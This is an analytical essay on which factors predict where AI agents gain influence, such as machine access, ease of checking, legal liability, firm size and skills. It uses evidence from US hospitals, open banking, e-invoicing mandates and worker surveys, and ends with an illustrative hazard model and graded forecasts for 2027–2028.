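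If law and liability determine where agents gain influence, agents will stay in advisory roles wherever a licensed or named person must answer for the result. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues more broadly that AI spreads only as fast as people and organizations change, which can take decades in high-stakes work. One of its examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, made by Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic health records. The tool had excellent access to the records and did well in Epic's own tests, but it missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what the doctor already knew.

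AI that assists with paperwork has spread much faster than this. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 31.5 percent of hospitals had generative AI built into their record system in 2024. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) put the share at 61 percent a year later. The most common use was drafting notes from a recording of the consultation. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument may still hold for treatment decisions, where they expected the delay.

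Firm size and skills are two other possible explanations. Large firms can spread fixed costs over more work, and firms with educated staff and capable managers should find more uses for AI. Both explain differences between firms in the same sector, which exposure and law mostly can't.

### Why software proves so little

Software development fits all of these explanations. Software can read and change code, exposure scores for the work are high, tests can run in seconds, and no one needs a licence to write a program. Many of the employers are large, and their staff are comfortable with new tools. So the early success of coding agents can't show which explanation is right.

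Ease of checking may also have made models good at programming. Developers train models partly by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check, and code is unusually easy to check that way. Better access to code would then add little to the explanation.

We can learn more from work that machines can access easily but whose results are slow to check, or the reverse. A bank's software can read an applicant's whole file and grant the loan, but the bank may wait years to learn whether the loan was a mistake. A freight broker's phone negotiations are much harder for software to access, but the broker knows within days whether the truck turned up. AI agents already negotiate freight rates by phone, while few British financial firms plan to let them approve outcomes for customers. This suggests that quick checking predicts agents' influence better than machine access does, though the larger losses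 and stricter rules in lending could also explain the difference.

### How much does each predictor explain?

The best data on what people use generative AI for come from Bick, Blandin and colleagues' *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). They surveyed about 5,000 American adults in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Each worker saw the ten most important tasks in their occupation, picked the ones they did, and then picked those they regularly used generative AI for. By May 2026, 45 percent of workers used generative AI for their job.

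Bick and colleagues compared these answers with several exposure scores. The table shows the percentage of the variation in use that each predictor explains, with 100 percent being a perfect fit.

| Predictor | What it predicts | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure, narrowest Eloundou score | Use across occupations | 5% |
| Exposure, broadest Eloundou score | Use across occupations | 50% |
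| Exposure, score by Felten and others | Use across occupations | 53% |
| Exposure, broadest Eloundou score | Use across tasks | 44% |
| Exposure, broadest Eloundou score | Whether a given worker uses it | 8% |
| Occupation | Whether a given worker uses it | 18% |
| Task | Whether a worker uses it for that task | 11% |
| Task and individual worker | Whether a worker uses it for that task | 44% |

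*Figures from Bick and colleagues, rounded. The last four rows use adjusted figures.*

Exposure explains about half the differences in AI use between occupations but very little about whether a particular worker uses AI. Most of the variation is between people who do similar work. The task alone explains 11 percent of the variation, and adding age, sex, race and education raises that only to 13 percent.

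Machine access could still explain part of this, although Bick and colleagues didn't measure it. Each worker has one main job, so the "individual" effect also includes that employer's systems and rules. If a company has connected an assistant to its files, a clerk's heavier use there would look like personal enthusiasm. Bick and colleagues propose learning as another explanation. Workers who had already used generative AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users. That resembles the work of connecting a system, done once by each person, though early users may simply be keener.

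The largest errors in the exposure scores are overestimates of generative AI use in clerical work. The scores predict that 52 percent of bank tellers use it, but only 18 percent do. For data entry clerks, the figures are 56 and 27 percent. Both jobs consist largely of operating digital systems, so a forecast based on access would probably have overestimated use too. Bick and colleagues suggest that standardized procedures, compliance rules and confidential data may limit use in these jobs. The scores also predict use in 26 percent of cases where workers prescribe treatments, but the actual figure is 5 percent, which fits the liability explanation.

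However, a survey of workers will miss an agent that replaces them. None of the respondents who arrange deliveries reported using generative AI for that task, yet one of the largest US freight brokers uses AI agents to answer every emailed request for a quote. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) raises the opposite problem, that a record of use doesn't show whether the worker relied on the result. The survey therefore measures assistance much better than influence.

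Pulito and colleagues did measure digitization among Danish firms, alongside size and skills. A model of whether firms adopted AI such as machine learning had a pseudo-R² of 0.11 when it used firm characteristics, including size and digitization. (A pseudo-R² is a rough measure of fit for yes-or-no outcomes and isn't comparable with the percentages above.) Adding the workforce's education, age and occupations raised it to 0.15, and adding sector and region raised it to 0.167, which still left most of the difference between adopters and other firms unexplained.

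In that model, a firm one standard deviation more digitized than another was 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to use such AI. Having 10 percent more employees was associated with an increase of only about half a point. By these estimates, one standard deviation of digitization is associated with about the same increase in adoption as having five to seven times as many employees. But digitization didn't significantly predict adoption in trade and transport.

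The Eloundou score, designed for language models, did not significantly predict which Danish firms adopted machine learning and similar technologies. Which predictor to use therefore depends on the kind of AI as well as the sector.

### US hospitals after 2009

Correlations like these can't show that access causes AI adoption. Better evidence could come from cases where someone opened up records for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, under a 2009 law, the US government paid hospitals that adopted electronic health records and used them in specified ways. The University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017) describes a comparison of 4,268 eligible hospitals with 851 ineligible ones from 2008 to 2015. The annual adoption rate rose from 3.2 percent before the payments to 14.2 percent afterwards in eligible hospitals, and from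 0.1 to 3.3 percent in ineligible ones. Subtracting one increase from the other gives an effect of about 8 percentage points a year.

The subsidies increased digitization. By 2015, 83.8 percent of hospitals outside the federal system had electronic records, up from 9.4 percent in 2008, according to *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals*. The ineligible hospitals were more specialized, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals, and may have had less use for the same systems.

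The experiment did not cover AI use. Later surveys do, but they have no unsubsidized group for comparison because they cover general acute care hospitals, nearly all of which could get the subsidy. They do show large differences in AI use by record supplier. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 90 percent of hospitals using the leading supplier had predictive AI in 2024, compared with 50 percent of those using any other. Predictive AI includes software that estimates which patients are likely to deteriorate.

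Hospitals chose their suppliers, and that choice is correlated with their money and size. In the same survey, 86 percent of hospitals that belonged to a larger system used predictive AI, compared with 37 percent of independent ones. Richwine and colleagues, using 2025 data, found that hospitals with Epic were still 21 percentage points more likely than others to use predictive AI after accounting for size, ownership, finances and system membership. Belonging to a larger system was associated with a 24-point difference.

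Epic's advantage was almost the same for generative AI, at 20 points, even though much generative AI works without structured records. If the advantage came from easier connection to patient records, it should have been smaller. Outside suppliers also provided some of the generative AI at 85 percent of the hospitals that had it. The advantage may therefore have more to do with which hospitals buy Epic, or with Epic's help in fitting new tools into daily work, than with machine-readable data.

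Differences in how hospitals use AI suggest that the stakes of a task matter too. In 2025, 70 percent of hospitals used AI to predict inpatients' health risks, but only 41 percent used it to recommend treatments, even though both uses draw on patient records. *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals* reports that the subsidies spread basic record-keeping but not data exchange with other institutions or advanced functions such as ordering treatment electronically.

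### Open banking

Banks know a lot about their customers' income and spending, which gives them an advantage over new lenders. Open banking rules require banks to share this information through APIs when the customer agrees. *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry* (Babina, Bahaj and colleagues, 2025) collected these rules from 168 countries and compared venture capital investment in financial technology companies before and after each country acted. It allowed for lasting differences between countries and for yearly trends in each region.

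After countries adopted the rules, investment in new lenders roughly doubled, rising by 0.72 on a logarithmic scale. Investment in companies dealing in digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies, barely changed. Those companies have little use for bank records, so this suggests that the rules didn't simply coincide with a boom in financial technology. However, an earlier version of the paper, *Customer data access and fintech entry* (2024), found that countries were more likely to adopt the rules where consumers had more trust in financial technology companies, and that trust could have attracted investors even without the rules.

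A British rule allows a cleaner comparison. After 2016, the nine largest banks had to share the account data of business customers with annual sales below £25 million. Babina and colleagues compared firms above and below that threshold, all with sales between £10 million and £40 million. Firms covered by the rule became 1.53 percentage points more likely to borrow from a new lender in a given year, a 29 percent increase over the average of 5.3 percent. Most of the new lenders were not banks. Firms below the threshold could still differ from larger ones in ways that changed after 2016, such as their treatment under other government schemes.

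Opening a record to outsiders can therefore change who makes a consequential decision, as the access hypothesis requires. But the new lenders were companies, and the study doesn't show how much of their lending was decided by software.

### Compulsory electronic invoices

Three provinces in Spain's Basque Country began requiring certified electronic invoices from 2021, while neighbouring provinces had no comparable rule. Approved software gives each invoice a unique code and sends it to the tax authority. A firm can now show lenders records that are much harder to fake, though lenders don't see the invoices automatically.

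In *When invoices go digital*, Casado, Giometti and colleagues (2026) followed more than 550,000 loans to almost 25,000 small and medium-sized firms from 2021 to 2024, comparing two of the Basque provinces with four neighbouring ones. Total lending didn't change, but firms that had already borrowed against their invoices got 2.1 percent more invoice credit and paid about 2.6 percent less for it. Total credit to other firms fell by 1.4 percent. If firms had simply wanted more loans, the price should have risen, so the banks probably changed their behaviour.

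The banks also became better at predicting defaults among firms that borrowed against invoices, and worse at predicting them among the rest. The spread of interest rates in the first group widened by about 34 percent, as banks distinguished more sharply between safe and risky borrowers. Better records gave the banks' risk assessments more influence over the rate each firm paid. These assessments don't involve AI agents, but agents that assess loans would benefit from the same records.

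The study has two main weaknesses. It includes only a short period before the rule took effect, during the pandemic, and the Basque authorities gave generous tax incentives to early adopters, which could have made those firms safer borrowers. Casado and colleagues controlled for a range of pandemic effects and found no unusual rise in reported sales. The effects they attributed to the rule also grew once it became compulsory.

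Italy's low AI use counts against the idea that electronic invoicing leads firms to adopt AI. Italian businesses have had to exchange structured invoices since January 2019, well before most of Europe, according to the European Commission. But 16.4 percent of Italian firms used AI in 2025, compared with 20 percent across the EU and 42 percent in Denmark, according to a summary of Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026). Italy has many small firms, and a lack of skills was the barrier that European firms cited most often. Italy's AI use may have been even lower without the invoicing rule, but the rule clearly didn't outweigh all the other factors.

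Mandates can also spread access beyond the firms they cover. In Peru, Bellon, Dabla-Norris and colleagues (2022) found that firms were more likely to adopt electronic invoices voluntarily when their trading partners had to use them. Comparing covered and uncovered firms could therefore understate a mandate's effect, because some uncovered firms will have adopted electronic invoices too.

### Four sectors in one table

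The table below scores four sectors on machine access and the rival explanations. Logistics covers only office work, such as quoting and booking, and physical industries cover work on sites and in factories. For each layer of access, a sector scores 2 if software could follow, read or operate most of its routine work in 2022, before language-model agents spread. It scores 1 if software could do so for some of that work and 0 if for little. The scarcest layer is the lowest of the three scores.

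A sector scores 2 on a rival explanation if most of its routine work has the relevant feature, 1 if some does, and 0 if little does. The five features are high exposure to language models, results that someone can check cheaply within a few days, no legal need for a named or licensed person, large employers, and staff with degrees.

The columns order the four sectors by how much influence agents now seem to have, from most to least. The sectors form six pairs, and a predictor scores one point for each pair it orders correctly and half a point for each tie. Random guessing would score three points on average.

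| Predictor | Logistics | Finance | Law | Physical industries | Points out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflows | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Records | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Levers of action | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Scarcest layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Exposure | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Ease of checking | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Legal permission | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Firm size | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3.5 |
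| Skills | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3.5 |

*Own assessment, based on the evidence for each sector.*

Machine access, exposure, checking and legal permission predict where AI agents gain influence equally well. Digital records alone, which most surveys of digitization measure, do no better than guessing. Access wrongly ranks finance above logistics, while checking and legal permission both wrongly rank physical industries above law.

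Combining predictors helps. Adding the scores for the scarcest layer and legal permission gets 5 of 6 points, and adding those for exposure and legal permission gets all 6 without using machine access.

That perfect score is weak evidence. Four sectors can appear in 24 different orders, so a random ranking without ties has a 1 in 24 chance of being right. With six random rankings, the chance that at least one is right is about 23 percent, and trying combinations raises it further.

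The scores also depend on judgment. If logistics were scored on a large freight broker's own systems, which were already open to software, it would get 2 for every layer. Access would then score 5.5 points, more than any other single predictor. But if the specialized AI in driverless trucks counted as an agent, physical industries might rank above law, and access would fall to 3.5. The order of the columns also depends partly on self-reports from a few freight companies.

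### A simple hazard model

Sectors are too broad for a good forecast, since a court's filing desk and its judges belong to the same one. A hazard model instead estimates the chance that something happens in a given year if it hasn't happened yet. Here, the event is that agents take or in effect decide at least a tenth of a certain type of action in one country. Suppose the yearly chance is

h = b × x × e × g

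The base rate, b, is the chance for an action with no obstacles. Machine access, x, runs from 0 to 1. The error factor, e, is 1 if mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo, and close to 0 if they could be disastrous. Legal permission, g, is 1 if no particular person must answer for the action, 0.5 if someone must, and 0.02 if the law reserves the decision for a person. The last value is above zero because laws can change.

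The chance that the event happens within t years is

1 − (1 − h)ᵗ

For example, if h is 0.20, the chance over two years is 1 − 0.8², or 36 percent. The next table uses b = 0.5 and covers the two years to the end of 2028. All the inputs are judgments, not estimates from data.

| Type of action | x | e | g | Yearly chance | Chance by end of 2028 | Chance with complete access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
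| Booking a truckload | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 25% | 44% | 75% |
| Paying a routine supplier bill | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 20% | 36% | 44% |
| Filing an undefended debt claim | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.5% | 14% | 23% |
| Approving a consumer loan | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 4.5% | 9% | 10% |
| Moving an excavator on an ordinary building site | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25% | 0.5% | 10% |
| Deciding a contested court case | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

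*Illustrative calculation.*

The model multiplies its factors, so complete machine access greatly raises its forecast of agents' influence over truck bookings but barely changes its forecast for court judgments. If the model added the factors instead, better court software would raise the forecast for judgments regardless of whether the law allowed agents to decide cases. Evidence from law makes multiplication more plausible, because better access there has mostly produced more filings.

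The model leaves out several important factors. Better AI models should raise b each year, and agents that can use ordinary screens raise x without anyone building an interface. Banks already approve many loans with conventional software, so agents have less to take over. The model also omits firm size and skills because they help more in predicting which firms adopt agents first than which types of action agents take over first.

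### Six predictions for 2027 and 2028

Nobody publishes counts of agents' actions, so checkable predictions have to rely on surveys, company reports and court rules. The predictions' probabilities follow the logic of the hazard model but were not calculated from it. The table also shows what someone might predict from machine access alone, or from the rival explanations alone, so that readers can compare the approaches.

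| Prediction | Date | Access alone | Rivals alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 33 percent of US businesses use AI in the last Census survey period ending in 2027 | End of 2027 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Manufacturing has a higher rate of AI use than retail, averaged over the last six Census surveys of 2027 | End of 2027 | 65% | 40% | 45% |
| Italian firms' AI use is below the EU average in Eurostat's figures for 2027 | End of 2027 | 40% | 85% | 80% |
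| A listed US freight broker reports that agents book more than half its truckloads without a person approving each one | End of 2028 | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| At least 10 percent of firms in the Bank of England's next AI survey let agents start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | End of 2028 | 80% | 30% | 50% |
| US federal courts or the civil courts of England and Wales let an AI agent sign a claim in place of a person | End of 2028 | 10% | 1% | 2% |

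*Own forecasts. A prediction is void if the survey it depends on doesn't appear or drops the question.*

The prediction about US businesses extends a recent trend. In Kent Applied's table, the rate of AI use is 25.0 percent for the survey that ended on 1 November 2026, after the Bureau had reworded its question again. If the rate keeps rising at its recent pace of about 8 percentage points a year, it will reach about 34 or 35 percent by the end of 2027. Businesses have also forecast their own use fairly well. In the winter of 2025–26, they expected the rate to reach 22 percent within six months, according to Bonney and colleagues, and it was 21.5 and 21.8 percent in the two July surveys.

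The other predictions separate the theories better. Manufacturing kept more digital records than retail in 2017 but had a slightly lower rate of AI use by 2026, so the access theory alone suggests that manufacturing will catch up. In the 2026 survey, the share of finance firms with such autonomous agents was 2 percent. The access theory predicts that this share will grow quickly because the systems are ready, while the liability theory predicts that it will stay low.

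The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, can grade each column. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

B = Σ(pᵢ − oᵢ)² / n

Here pᵢ is the probability given to prediction i, oᵢ is 1 if the prediction comes true and 0 if it doesn't, and n is the number of predictions. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

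If Italian firms are still below the EU average, the forecast based on access alone scores (0.40 − 1)², or 0.36, where lower is better. The forecast based on the rival explanations scores (0.85 − 1)², or about 0.02, and the combined forecast scores 0.04. If Italy catches up, the access forecast scores 0.40², or 0.16, the rival forecast scores about 0.72, and the combined forecast scores 0.64. Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so forecasters do best on average by giving the probability they actually believe.

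Six predictions are too few to tell with much confidence which explanation forecasts best. One surprise in Italy could lower the rival explanations' scores by more than they gain on several of the other predictions. The test would be much stronger if forecasters used the same approaches to make predictions about a hundred types of action.
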